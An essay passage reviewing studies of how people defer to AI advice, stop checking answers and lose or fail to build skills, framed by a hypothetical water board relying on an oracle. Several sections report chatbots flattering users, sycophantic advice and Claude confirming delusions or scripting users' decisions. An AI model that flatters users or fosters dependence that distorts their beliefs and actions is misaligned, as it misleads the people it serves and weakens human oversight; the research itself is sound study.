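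Forethought's *Design Sketches* (2025) includes two tools of this kind. One would attach helpful context to misleading content anywhere on the internet, and the other would highlight persuasive but potentially misleading language. The 2026 article adds tools that show where a claim came from and how reliable its source has been. It also describes a "guardian coach" that warns users when they are about to do something they might regret. The coach is rather like the earring, except that it speaks only occasionally and leaves the user to find an alternative.

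The water board could benefit from such tools. Suppose its oracle is right 95% of the time overall, and a published track record breaks this down by type of question. Nine in ten questions are about engineering, and the oracle gets 98% of those right. The rest are about how the farmers upstream will react, and it gets only 70% of those right. If the board is right 75% of the time on both kinds of question, it should nearly always defer to the oracle on engineering. When they disagree about the farmers, the board will be right 56% of the time and should follow its own judgement. With the track record, the board would make better decisions than either it or the oracle could make alone.

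An oracle that was better at everything would leave no such gap. The tools could still show the board members how the recommendation would change if they gave the river more weight, which would help them make a choice about values even if they never caught a mistake.

Forethought doesn't predict that any of this will happen. In the same article, it warns that AI could flood people with plausible falsehoods, help governments and companies manipulate them, and make the world change too fast for anyone to follow. People might trust early tools too much and keep using them after better ones appeared. They might also lose the ability to think critically if they handed more and more of their thinking to AI. Yang, Casper and colleagues (2026) likewise warn in *AI Epistemic Risks* that AI threatens people's collective ability to reason well and form accurate beliefs.

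Forethought expects the first steps to matter a lot, because people with good tools find it easier to recognise other good tools. In an invented example, a town adopts one new source of advice each year, and its chance of picking a good one equals its current skill at judging. A good source raises that skill by five percentage points and a bad one lowers it by five. On average, a town that starts at 60% gains one point in the first year and a town that starts at 40% loses one, and the gap tends to widen. In the past, such spirals slowed because they took human effort to sustain and because people adapted. Forethought thinks AI could supply that effort cheaply and move faster than people can adapt.

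Technical difficulty may not be the main obstacle. In *AI for AI for Epistemics*, Forethought expects that AI will do more and more of the work of developing these tools, so anyone willing to spend enough on computing power could build strong versions quickly. The tools' effect will depend partly on what people ask for. Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026) observe in *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* that people already often use language models instead of traditional search, and frequently get personal and highly specialised advice from them. A single answer, unlike a list of search results, doesn't leave the user to compare the sources.

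The water board would face the same choice every Monday. Its oracle could begin each recommendation with its track record, the doubtful assumptions and the effect on the river. That would help if the members read this information, but after several years of good advice they might read only the last line and vote yes.

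## Do people stop checking the answers?

A board member may have good reason to read only the last line of the oracle's twelve pages, since the rest has been right for years. Long before chatbots existed, psychologists described this habit in people who work with machines. Experiments from 2025 and 2026 test whether people do the same when an AI answers their questions.

### Complacency and automation bias

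Automation complacency means monitoring a machine too little because it usually works. A hydrologist is complacent if she stops measuring the reservoir because the oracle's figures have always been right. If she measures it, finds the level two metres below the oracle's figure and still believes the oracle, she shows automation bias.

In their 2010 review, *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey treated the two as related problems of attention. People have limited attention, and they give a machine less of it as they come to trust it.

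The rarer a machine's errors are, the fewer a checker catches for the same amount of work. Suppose the hydrologist spends two hours on each of 50 recommendations a year, catches 80% of the bad ones and wrongly objects to 5% of the good ones. If one recommendation in five is bad, she catches eight a year and raises two false alarms. If one in 500 is bad, she catches one about every twelve and a half years, after 1,250 hours of work and about 31 false alarms. By then, her colleagues would probably have stopped listening to her, and the authority might have assigned her other work.

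The checking could still be worth the money. If her time costs $100 an hour and a bad recommendation costs the city $50 million, the authority spends $125,000 to prevent that loss. But in an ordinary week she would find nothing wrong, so only the calculation would give her a reason to keep checking carefully.

### Puzzles with planted errors

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, tested how often people catch a chatbot's mistakes. They ran three experiments with 1,372 people and 9,593 trials, and registered their hypotheses in advance. They call it "cognitive surrender" when people adopt an AI's output with minimal scrutiny, overriding their own intuition and deliberation. They contrast this with using a calculator, where people hand over one step but keep thinking about the problem.

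Participants solved seven puzzles adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, in which a wrong answer comes to mind quickly and the right one takes some thought. In the best-known puzzle, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Most participants could consult a chatbot, OpenAI's GPT-4o, beside each puzzle. Hidden instructions made it give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, chosen at random, with a short, confident explanation. Participants could ignore, question or overrule it.

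In the first experiment, 359 people took part in a laboratory, 121 of them without a chatbot. In the third, 450 people took part online. About half of them could earn 20 cents and a ticket for a $20 lottery for each right answer, and they also learned after each puzzle whether they had been right. The table gives the share of puzzles people solved.

| | No AI | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
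| First experiment | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% |
| Third experiment, no reward or feedback | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% |
| Third experiment, reward and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% |

In the first experiment, correct answers from the chatbot raised people's accuracy by about 25 percentage points, and incorrect ones lowered it by about 14. Access to the chatbot also raised people's average confidence in their answers from 65% to 77%, although about half of the chatbot's answers were false. People who happened to get more false answers were not significantly less confident.

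Press reports have given two figures for how often people accepted the AI's wrong answers, about 80% and about 73%. Both come from the paper and count only the puzzles on which someone opened the chat and the AI was wrong. The first, 79.8%, is from the first experiment alone, and the second, 73.2%, pools all the experiments. In 19.7% of the pooled cases people overruled the AI and got the puzzle right, and in 7.1% they overruled it but still got the puzzle wrong.

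Neither figure means that people accept three-quarters of all the wrong answers an AI could give them. In the first experiment, people opened the chat on only 52.8% of the puzzles where it would mislead them, so they accepted its wrong answer on about 42% of those puzzles. Some of them would have given the same answer without help, because it was the tempting one, and people with no chatbot got more than half the puzzles wrong. The 14-point drop in accuracy is therefore a better measure of the harm than the 80%.

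The experiments also can't fully separate careless people from persuaded ones. Shaw and Nave count anyone who follows a wrong answer as surrendering, but some of those people may have read the explanation carefully and found it convincing. The distinction may not matter much for the water board, since the bad plan goes ahead either way, but it does affect the remedy, because telling people to pay attention won't help those who already do.

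Rewards and feedback raised the share of wrong answers that people overruled from 20% to 42%. People also followed right answers slightly more often, so they weren't just becoming suspicious of everything. But rewards and feedback also improved people's unaided scores. When the chatbot was wrong, the rewarded group scored about 19 points below its own unaided score, and the other group scored about 12 points below. The rewarded group's drop was larger because they would have solved more of the puzzles themselves. The comparison is rough, since each person did only one puzzle unaided in that experiment.

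The second experiment gave some people only 30 seconds per puzzle. Those who used the chatbot at least twice answered 71% of puzzles correctly when the chatbot was right and 12% when it was wrong. A board that turned to its oracle because a drought left no time for hearings would be under similar time pressure.

People who said they trusted AI more made more errors by following it, while those who scored higher on a short intelligence test, or who enjoyed effortful thinking, made fewer. In the second experiment, 170 of the 485 participants used the chatbot once or never, and they did about as well as people working alone. So about a third of the participants still relied on their own judgement, at least over seven puzzles.

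### Fewer people say "I don't know"

A cautious board can vote yes, vote no, or admit that it doesn't know and put off the vote. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) tested whether people still admit they don't know when an AI offers an answer. Based on this paper, news outlets reported in July 2026 that AI had nearly eliminated such admissions.

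Across five experiments, 3,132 people answered the same six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in the animated film *Momo* or the vehicle Monica drives in *Like a Cat on a Highway*. They could always decline to answer. Marcoccia and colleagues chose these details because few people write about them online, which makes a language model likely to invent an answer. The model they used, Step 3.5 Flash, was wrong almost every time. They also tried three stronger models, which often got five of the questions right but all failed on Monica's vehicle.

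The researchers wanted the AI's advice to be bad because it is hard to tell sensible trust from carelessness if the AI is usually right. In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36% of the questions, and people who could consult it declined 6%. In a repeat with prerecorded AI answers, the figures were 44% and 3%.

*AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* (Constantin, 2026) reports the fall from 44% to 3% alongside a fall in accuracy from 27% to 9% and a rise in confidence from 30% to 76%. Readers could easily take these for results of one experiment. The numbers are all real and point the same way, but no single group of participants produced all of them. The accuracy figures combine the groups in several experiments that had no money at stake. The confidence figures come from a single experiment, in which people declined 17% of the questions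 without AI and 1% with it.

The fall in accuracy is more surprising than the fall in "I don't know" answers. If people had used the AI only for questions they couldn't answer, they would have given more wrong answers and just as many right ones. They gave fewer right ones, so the AI's advice must have replaced some right answers that they knew or could have worked out.

Marcoccia and colleagues then paid people 10 cents for each right answer and charged them 10 cents for each wrong one. With a reminder before every question, people with access to the AI consulted it on about 4.5 of the six questions instead of 5.3. Their accuracy rose from 11% to 16%, and they declined to answer 8% of the questions instead of 2%. People without AI declined 41% under the same rules. When the advice appeared automatically, people declined 1% of the questions without money at stake and 7% with it.

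The researchers compare this with an older finding by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick that people make fewer errors from following automated aids when someone holds them accountable for accuracy. They conclude that AI changes people's willingness to use their own judgement, not their ability to use it. That seems a fair conclusion to draw from a session lasting a few minutes.

This would probably happen less in a boardroom. A wrong answer about a cartoon turtle harms nobody, and people may assume that a researcher who puts an AI tool next to a question wants them to use it. Marcoccia and colleagues also note that they haven't tested an AI that is usually right. With such an AI, people might decline to answer even less often, but answering would usually be the right choice.

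### Whether people learn from experience

If people could learn how reliable a particular adviser was, they would need to check its answers less often and would know when to start checking again. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people could learn this in five conversations. Participants first answered 30 two-choice questions on physics, probability, logic and facts. They then discussed five of them with an adviser, for up to five minutes each, and could change their answers. Depending on the group, the AI argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never.

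When people saw the correct answer after each conversation, they learned to follow helpful assistants more often (67% of the time) than unhelpful ones (21%). Without that feedback, an assistant that was always wrong persuaded people 48% of the time, compared with 38% for one that was always right. Jones and colleagues treat the two as equally persuasive. People apparently couldn't tell from the conversations alone which kind of assistant they had.

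People's reliance on the assistant started high and fell only when they saw evidence of mistakes. This matters for the water board because an oracle that is nearly always right would give it very little such evidence, and evidence about a thirty-year plan would take a long time to arrive. Reports of leaks come back within weeks, so the board might know how far to trust the oracle on leaks while knowing almost nothing about how good its long-range plans are.

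In another of the experiments, which did give feedback, participants relied on AI advisers 83% of the time and on human ones 65%. Flattering the listener was the tactic most closely associated with success. This is a concern because *Tailored to you* (2026), a study of personalised chatbots, cites research by Cheng and colleagues in which several AI models gave more sycophantic advice than people did. The chatbots people now consult often flatter them, which an oracle that only reports what it believes would not do.

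### Following personal advice

Many of the questions people bring to a chatbot, unlike laboratory questions, have no answer that a researcher can look up. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems, studied advice about people's own lives in *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025). It recruited 2,302 people representative of the British population. Most talked with GPT-4o for 20 minutes about their health, career or relationships, while a control group talked with it about hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of the first group said they had followed its advice, compared with 59.5% of the control group.

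Reported compliance depended little on the stakes. It stayed above 60% for advice that an automated grader rated as highly consequential, hard to reverse or time-consuming, and 62% of people with the most severe problems said they had followed the advice. Giving the chatbot personal details about the user raised reported compliance slightly, from 73.6% to 77.7%. People were also more likely to follow advice that surprised them, which suggests they weren't only following advice that confirmed what they already thought.

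The researchers found no measurable lasting benefit from the advice. Just after the conversation, people who had discussed a personal problem felt worse than people who had discussed hobbies, but the difference had gone by the follow-up. People who followed advice reported greater well-being than people who didn't, but this was equally true of advice about hobbies. Those who followed it may have been more ready to change something.

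This study is closer to the scenario than the puzzles are, because the advice was mostly decent and people reported acting on it. But because the advice was mostly decent, the study cannot show whether they would have noticed bad advice. A filter removed harmful messages before anyone saw them, and only 22 of the 2,302 people would have received one without it. Someone who follows a chatbot's suggestion to walk each morning may have thought it through first. The findings also rest on people's own accounts of what they did after one conversation, and few of the conversations concerned anything very serious. A water board should still worry that people did not reject more advice when more depended on it, because one would expect more rejections if they were checking that advice more carefully.

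People don't always follow an adviser they trust, though. Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, had people decide how to make a donation after talking to an AI, another person or nobody. Participants rated the AI as more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers, and it gave them more facts and reasons. Yet the donations were much the same in all three groups. People may hold on to their own view more firmly when they are giving something up, or when the choice depends on their values rather than on a fact they lack. If so, the board would defer to the oracle about the pumps well before it deferred about the river.

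### What people ask Claude to decide

None of these experiments shows what people do when no researcher has set them a task. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations that people had with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, during one week in December 2025. Several of the researchers work at Anthropic. Claude itself classified the conversations so staff did not have to read them.

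They call a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that the person's beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements are not authentically their own, or their actions do not fit their values. A transcript seldom reveals somebody's real values, so the study mostly measures the *potential* for such harm. Anthropic's own summary gives the rates for severe cases:

| Severe potential for | Typical example | Rate |
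|---|---|---|
| Distorted beliefs | Claude confirms a delusion | 1 in 1,300 conversations |
| Distorted value judgements | The user hands moral judgement to Claude | 1 in 2,100 |
| Distorted actions | The user lets Claude make many decisions | 1 in 6,000 |

Mild cases of each kind were much more common, occurring in between one in 50 and one in 70 conversations. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one of the three kinds, compared with under 1% of conversations about software.

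The last row of the table is most like the water board's final phase. In the conversations it covers, people asked what to say to a partner or an employer, sent Claude's words unchanged, and came back for the next instruction. Some later wrote that they regretted it, with remarks such as "it wasn't me". Signs that people had acted against their own values appeared in 0.018% of all conversations, and signs that they had adopted false beliefs in 0.048%. Sharma and colleagues regard these as lower bounds, because people who regret a message often don't return to tell the chatbot.

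Claude gave these users verdicts and scripts because they asked for them. Among rated conversations, those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment got a higher share of thumbs-up than average. The share was below average where people seemed to regret what they had done, but above average where they had come to believe something false and acted on it. People who have been misled usually don't know it, so they have no reason to give a thumbs-down.

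These rates are low, but they are per conversation and a poor guide to how many people are affected. If people had 500 conversations a year, each with the same one-in-6,000 chance of a severe case of the last kind, about 8% of them would have at least one such case in a year. More likely, a few heavy users account for most cases, which would mean that far fewer people are affected, but much more seriously. The study analyzed each conversation separately, so its data can't show which is true.

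The study also covers only one company's chatbot. Its classifier came within one level of the human rating more than 95% of the time, but that is a fairly lenient test on a four-level scale. In a separate sample of rated conversations, moderate and severe cases became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, though the mix of people who leave ratings may also have changed.

The definition also leaves out much of this scenario. Sharma and colleagues say that deference is not disempowering in itself, and that losing a skill need not be either, as when people with satellite navigation forget how to steer by the stars. On their account, a person who asks an oracle about everything, gets true answers and acts in line with their own values is not disempowered. Krook would regard the same person as close to a slave. The study can therefore show that harmful dependence is rare among today's users,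 but that doesn't answer people who object to dependence even when it does no visible harm.

### From one session to many years

The researchers planted far more errors than a good oracle would make. Shaw and Nave's chatbot was wrong about half the time, and the chatbot in the film experiments was nearly always wrong. It is foolish to accept almost every answer from such chatbots, but it would be sensible with an oracle that is wrong once in 500 answers, because people who overrule a better judge mostly make things worse. The high acceptance rates in these experiments therefore don't show that people would defer too much to a reliable oracle.

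People working alone could solve nearly half the puzzles, but a wrong answer from a chatbot still misled many of them. They could have caught the error, had time to do so in most cases, and were completely free to disagree. Years of excellent advice would presumably make them less alert, because both complacency research and the five-conversation experiments suggest that people become more careful only after they see mistakes. Nobody has run the experiment that would settle this, in which the same people would use a nearly perfect adviser for years with a few errors hidden among its answers.

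Some differences favour the board. Its members know their city, they have colleagues, and they may lose an election over a bad decision, which is a stronger incentive than 10 cents. The hydrologist is an expert, unlike a student seeing a physics puzzle for the first time. Institutions can also assign people to check instead of leaving it to each person's mood. If each of nine members independently had a 20% chance of reading the whole recommendation, there would be about an 87% chance that at least one would read it. But each might skip it because they assume somebody else has read it, and then having nine members would not make a check any more likely than having one.

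The reward-and-feedback results suggest a practical remedy. The authority could slip known errors into the oracle's recommendations a few times a year, see whether the staff catch them, and tell the staff how they did. Errors would then be common enough to be worth looking for, and the board could measure whether its final say still works as a check. But the authority can only plant mistakes that somebody there knows how to make, so staff could become very good at finding a misplaced decimal point and still miss the subtle kind of error that Lem described.

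### What developers ask of their models

Developers could also design the oracle to make people check its answers. OpenAI's revised Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave, names human agency as one of five values (*An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, October 2026). But the document is founded on faithfulness to human intent, and it treats a person's instructions as ordinarily the clearest signal of what that person values. If a chair writes "just tell me what to sign," the model would have to judge whether following that clear instruction supports or weakens the chair's agency.

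*Claude's new constitution*, which Anthropic published in January 2026, says that Claude should generally put safety first when its aims conflict. Safety here means not undermining appropriate human oversight of AI. Anthropic's reason is that current models may be mistaken or have flawed values. But an oracle could follow this rule perfectly while the people who are supposed to oversee it stop checking its answers, because a rule for the AI can't make people check them.

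A chatbot also has to learn its developer's written principles in training. Sharma and colleagues tested a preference model, which scores a chatbot's replies during training by how likely people are to prefer them. Developers had trained this one to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. The test used 360 invented prompts in which users tried to hand over their judgement. Choosing the replies the model scored highest did not change the rate of disempowering answers much. A developer who wanted the oracle to hand some questions back to users would have to reward that behaviour deliberately, and might have to accept fewer thumbs-up.

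## Does unused judgement decay, and does it return?

A board that has stopped checking its oracle's answers can start again only if someone there still knows how. Engineers faced this problem when they automated factories, decades before people could ask chatbots for advice.

### Bainbridge's irony

Engineers automate the parts of a job they know how to automate and leave the rest to a human operator, who also has to take over when something goes wrong. Bainbridge argued in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that this leaves the operator with the hardest cases but takes away the practice needed to handle them. An experienced operator can bring an industrial process to a new level with a few smooth adjustments. An operator who has spent years watching a machine do this may overshoot and make the process swing around its target, and then can't easily tell whether the plant is faulty or the adjustment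 was clumsy.

Mental skills also fade without use. Bainbridge pointed out that people recall knowledge easily only if they use it often, and that they build it by trying things and seeing what happens, which classroom lessons can't replace. Operators also need to know the plant's current state. Those who ran plants by hand might arrive up to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for it. Someone who has to overrule a machine in an emergency starts without that knowledge and has no time to build it.

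Bainbridge also considered computers that tell the operator what to do, which is close to the oracle's role. An operator who follows advice reacts more slowly than one who works out the steps, and gets "no practice in being 'intelligent'". If the operator merely passes the computer's instructions on to the machinery, the computer might as well work the machinery itself.

Bainbridge suggested letting operators run the plant by hand for a short period in every shift or, failing that, training them on simulators. The water authority could similarly have its staff plan one week's pumping each month before they see the oracle's schedule. Planting known errors in the oracle's advice is riskier. Bainbridge warned that operators stop trusting a computer if somebody artificially raises its failure rate. The most reliable systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators get the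 least practice, but that spending would be hard to defend if the oracle had been right for ten years.

### Three effects that look alike

People who claim that AI weakens minds often confuse three effects. People may do worse for a while after losing a tool they had got used to, they may lose a skill, or they may never learn it. At the water board, a temporary slump might pass in an afternoon and a hydrologist who is out of practice might recover with practice, but if the board never trained a hydrologist, there is no skill to recover.

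Researchers can detect a slump by testing people just after removing the AI tool. To detect a lost skill, they have to test the same people without help before those people start using the tool and again long afterwards. To find out whether people fail to learn, they can teach some beginners with AI and others without it, then test everybody without it.

Lee, Sarkar and colleagues surveyed 319 knowledge workers for the much-cited study *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (2025). The workers reported putting less effort into thinking when they used generative AI, as one would expect with any labour-saving tool, such as a calculator. The survey didn't test whether anyone had become worse at thinking, and people's reports of their own effort may be inaccurate.

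### Fractions after the chatbot disappears

Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, tested whether people do worse after losing AI help. They ran three randomised experiments with 1,222 Americans, two using fraction problems and one using reading questions. Some participants had a chatbot, GPT-5, beside the problems. It already had the solutions, so they could get one just by typing "answer?". The researchers then removed the chatbot without warning and gave everyone three more problems to solve alone. Participants could skip any problem, and their pay didn't depend on their answers.

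| | Solved, never had AI | Solved, AI removed | Skipped, never had AI | Skipped, AI removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first experiment | 74% | 57% | 11% | 20% |
| Fractions, second experiment | 77% | 71% | 7% | 10% |
| Reading | 89% | 76% | 1% | 8% |

The first row probably exaggerates the effect. Liu and colleagues left out anyone who solved fewer than three of the twelve practice problems. This removed weak participants from the group without AI, but weak participants with AI could reach three by copying its answers. The second experiment used a test beforehand instead, and the gap shrank from 17 percentage points to 6. The difference in skipping was no longer statistically significant in that experiment, though it was in the reading experiment.

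In the second experiment, 61% of the people with AI said they had used it mainly to get answers. They later solved 65% of the test problems, compared with 76% for people who had asked for hints and 77% for people who never had AI. This suggests that hints do no harm, but people chose how to use the chatbot. Those who had it but said they never used it solved 89%, well above the 77% for people without it. They were presumably more able or more determined, even though the groups had scored about the same beforehand. The gap between people who asked for hints and people who asked for answers may have a similar cause.

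People don't forget fractions in fifteen minutes, so these experiments can't have measured the loss of a skill. The people who copied answers had practised on a dozen or so fewer problems. Liu and colleagues also suggest that instant answers change people's sense of how long a problem should take, so working alone feels harder than before. They tested everyone immediately and say they don't know whether the effect lasts for hours or days, or whether daily use would make it larger.

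### Colonoscopies in Poland and Norway

The best evidence that experts lose skills comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor passes a camera through the bowel and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI can mark suspicious spots on the video. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that had introduced such a system, and compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after.

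*Augmentation or erosion?*, a critical review of AI in clinical reasoning, reports that in 1,443 unassisted procedures by 19 experienced doctors, the share in which they found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. If that continued, doctors would miss adenomas in about 60 more of every 1,000 patients. The review found no other direct evidence that medical AI causes deskilling. It also notes that the centres did not assign procedures at random, so the patients, the season or a wider trend could have caused some of the fall. The margin of error for the fall is also wide, from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

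A Norwegian trial found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 procedures before they had AI, while they used it, and after the researchers removed it. The researchers measured the share of procedures in which the doctor found a polyp at least 5 millimetres across. For the seven less experienced doctors, the share rose from 32% to 40% with AI, then fell to 36% without it. For the six experienced doctors, it stayed at 27% or 28%. Neither group's results after the AI was removed differed significantly from its results before the AI was introduced.

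Pedersen and colleagues offer an explanation that would fit both studies. The Polish doctors were still using AI in some procedures during the months when they did others without it, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it altogether. The Polish decline might therefore be a temporary effect that goes away once doctors stop using AI.

This is encouraging, but the Norwegian trial is a fairly weak test. The AI didn't help the experienced doctors, who may have paid it little attention, and people are unlikely to lose a skill to a tool they don't rely on. The margin of error for that group also allows for a fall from 28% to about 23%, nearly as large as the Polish one. The less experienced doctors were still learning, and an average of nearly a year and a half passed between their first and last phases, so ordinary progress could have hidden a loss. Three of them did 25 or fewer procedures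 after the AI was removed.

Trainees may even benefit from AI. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) looked back at the later work of six doctors and found that those who had trained with AI scored better on quality measures, though six doctors are too few to settle the question.

### Beginners who let the machine do the work

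There is stronger evidence that people fail to learn when a machine does the task for them. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) tested 52 programmers, who had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, a Python library none of them had used. Half could ask a chatbot that could write all the code. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. According to Anthropic, which supported the research, the AI group scored 50% on average and the other group 67%. The AI group was not significantly faster, partly because some people spent up to 11 minutes composing questions.

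The gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code. People without AI had run into more errors during the task and learned from having to fix them. This is a problem for plans that rely on people to supervise machines, because supervisors need to be able to find errors.

Shen and Tamkin watched recordings of the sessions and sorted the AI users by how they used it. The twelve who had the chatbot write or repair their code averaged about 33% on the quiz. Another twelve, who asked it to explain ideas or the code it had written, averaged about 69%, slightly more than people without AI. The most successful pattern, generating code and then asking questions about it, took about four and a half minutes longer than just pasting the code in. But only two people followed it, and everyone chose their own approach, so better learners may simply have asked better questions.

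A later study of 55 programming students, *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026), tested memory again after two days. By then, 41% of the students who used AI could not recall a single line of the code they had submitted, compared with 4% of those who wrote it themselves. Recalling a line is a sign that the student paid attention to the code, though it is not very useful in itself.

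Schools provide larger samples. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) describes an experiment by Bastani and colleagues with about 1,000 high-school students. Unrestricted access to GPT-4 raised their grades on practice problems by 48%, but they scored 17% lower than other students on an exam without it. The paper then looks for the same pattern in millions of records from a commercial maths platform, covering almost three years after ChatGPT's release. Students started spending less time on problems they could easily paste into a chatbot than on problems with graphs, which were harder to paste. They also did worse on supervised tests of problems that were easy to paste.

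These students may have felt they were learning because their homework was going well. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), a study of logic puzzles, likewise found that people's scores while using AI overestimated how well they would do alone. A water authority that judged its young engineers by the quality of the plans they submitted would make the same mistake.

### Go and chess after the machines won

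If superhuman advice always weakened people's judgement, professional Go players should have got worse. Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, and later programs are far stronger. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* reports that AlphaGo Zero reached 5,185 on the Elo scale, which rates players by their results against one another, while no human has passed 3,900. With that gap, the best human would expect to win about one game in 1,600.

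*Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (2023) used a Go program to judge 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021, and found that their decisions became significantly better after superhuman programs arrived. The players also made more moves that nobody had played before, and these tended to be better than new moves had been in the past.

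*Computers and chess masters*, a review of AI's effect on elite players, describes two further studies. In one, the quality of professionals' moves stayed fairly level until a free program appeared in early 2017, then rose by about two percentage points in under two years, with younger players improving most. In the other, Go players in the Korean army, who had no access to such programs, did not improve significantly, while their peers outside the army did. That comparison makes it much more likely that the programs caused the improvement.

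It is less clear how much of the improvement is due to better judgement. Treacy (2025) reports in *AI Shapes Human Decision Making in Go* that players made better decisions when they used strategies the AI suggested. Some players may have memorised openings, and moves new to human play may have come from the AI. But players can't rely on memory for a whole game, because their opponents soon make unexpected moves.

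Chess players had a similar experience much earlier, when the first chess computers spread in the 1970s and 1980s, reaching some places sooner than others. *Training with AI* (Gaessler and Piezunka, 2023) uses data on more than 20,000 players and 500,000 tournament games from this period. Training with a computer raised a player's rating by roughly 11 Elo points a year, which would lift the expected score against a formerly equal opponent from 50% to about 51.6%. Weaker players gained the most, and players near world-champion level gained nothing. The computers didn't make human mistakes, so people who trained with them missed the chance to learn to exploit such mistakes.

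### AI as a teacher

Chatbots can also help people learn, although the research is uneven. *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (Walker, Fesler and colleagues, November 2026), a review from Stanford's AI Hub for Education, drew on a repository of 1,686 papers, of which only 52 met its standard for showing cause and effect. It concludes that students seem to learn more when AI explains new material than when it does their work for them, but that neither use helps consistently.

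In one study, 211 American undergraduates learned about an unfamiliar technical topic. Those who used AI knew more than those who used traditional resources, both immediately and a week later. In another study, an AI tutor helped middle-school students only when the software made them answer three questions correctly in a row before moving on. In a third, 770 Taiwanese students took a five-month course with the same AI tutor. Those whose practice problems adapted to their behaviour did better on an unassisted exam than those who got a fixed sequence.

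Hints don't always teach more than answers. In the high-school experiment by Bastani and colleagues, a tutor that gave only hints raised practice grades without lowering exam grades. But Walker and colleagues also describe an experiment in which 199 college students learned more from an immediate answer with an explanation than from a chatbot that began with encouragement and hints. A good explanation may teach more than a vague hint. The students also had to attempt the task before they saw any feedback, which copying homework from a chatbot doesn't require.

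Deming (2026), in *The education of an AI skeptic*, is more optimistic. Deming, an economist who had expected AI to harm learning, read 75 studies and counted 49 as broadly positive, 16 as mixed or null and 10 as negative. The proportions were similar among the 14 that had definitely published their plans in advance, which makes it less likely that researchers had hidden bad results. But Deming chose the studies, and many tested carefully designed tools rather than students' everyday use of chatbots. Deming's own example of everyday use is a Brown University course whose students averaged 96% on a take-home exam and 49% on a supervised one.

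Summaries of this research call for particular caution. Barshay (2026), in *39 meta-analyses, 39 positive findings*, reported on an audit that found serious flaws in meta-analyses, which combine the results of earlier studies. All 39 had concluded that AI helps, which is remarkable given that the better experiments have mixed results.

### Feedback, effort and a reason to stay good

Professional Go players and students who copy their homework both have access to machines that outperform them, but the professionals get quick and accurate feedback. A Go program can show how much each move helped or hurt a player's chances, and the next tournament shows whether the lesson worked. A doctor who misses an adenoma usually hears nothing, and the patient may develop cancer years later. Without feedback, people can't correct a decline in their skill because they don't know about it.

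The professionals also still do the work. Yao (2026), in *When the Scaffold Stays On*, calls AI a "complement" when it supports a learner's practice and a "substitute" when it replaces that practice. A chess computer replaced the opponent, so its owner had to keep thinking, whereas a coding assistant can replace the learner. Robots in operating theatres had the same effect, because the expert at the console could do more of the operation alone. Trainees had less to do, and some had to find other ways to learn.

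Finally, the professionals have a reason to stay good, because they have to play without the machine. Yao studied the effect of such a rule on 10,419 people who practise on Codeforces, a programming website that can't effectively stop them using AI. Some also entered elite contests with supervised finals where AI is forbidden. Yao couldn't see who used AI, but looked for signs of it, such as solving more problems at the first attempt. Among people who never reached the elite contests, those with stronger signs of AI use improved more slowly, by about 18 rating points or 6% of the average gain. There was no clear loss among those who did reach them. In one contest, recent entrants whose practice had shifted most towards these signs did somewhat better.

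Yao thinks the qualifying rounds filter out people who use AI to avoid practice, leaving those who use it to practise. If so, the contests select good learners more than they create them. The evidence is also indirect, because someone who had simply become a better programmer would solve more problems at the first attempt too.

Experience may matter as well. Yao describes a three-month experiment in which patent lawyers drafted documents with AI and later did a task without it. Senior lawyers did better than colleagues who had never had the AI. Junior lawyers did no better on average, but more of them did either very well or very badly, perhaps because some had learned from the AI and others had relied on it. Yao also mentions recruiters who received a high-quality AI tool and then put in less effort, deferred to it and stopped improving. An oracle would be better than any of these tools,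 so people would presumably be more tempted to rely on it.

The water board has almost none of the conditions that maintain a Go player's judgement. It learns the results of a thirty-year plan only after thirty years. The oracle does the planning, and no rule requires the board to plan without it. The authority could change some of this by having its engineers forecast the September water level before seeing the oracle's forecast, then compare both with the measurement. They could also run the system without the oracle in an annual exercise. Pay or promotion would have to depend on that exercise, or people would not take it seriously. Even then, some would secretly use the oracle. In two of Shen and Tamkin's pilot studies, between a quarter and about a third of the people told to work without AI used it anyway.

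### Whether lost judgement comes back

Much less is known about recovery than about decline. Liu and colleagues did not follow people after the session, the programming students took their last test after two days, and Walker and colleagues found no evidence on whether gains in learning persist beyond the short term. The Norwegian trial comes closest to testing recovery, but it found no lasting loss that people could recover from.

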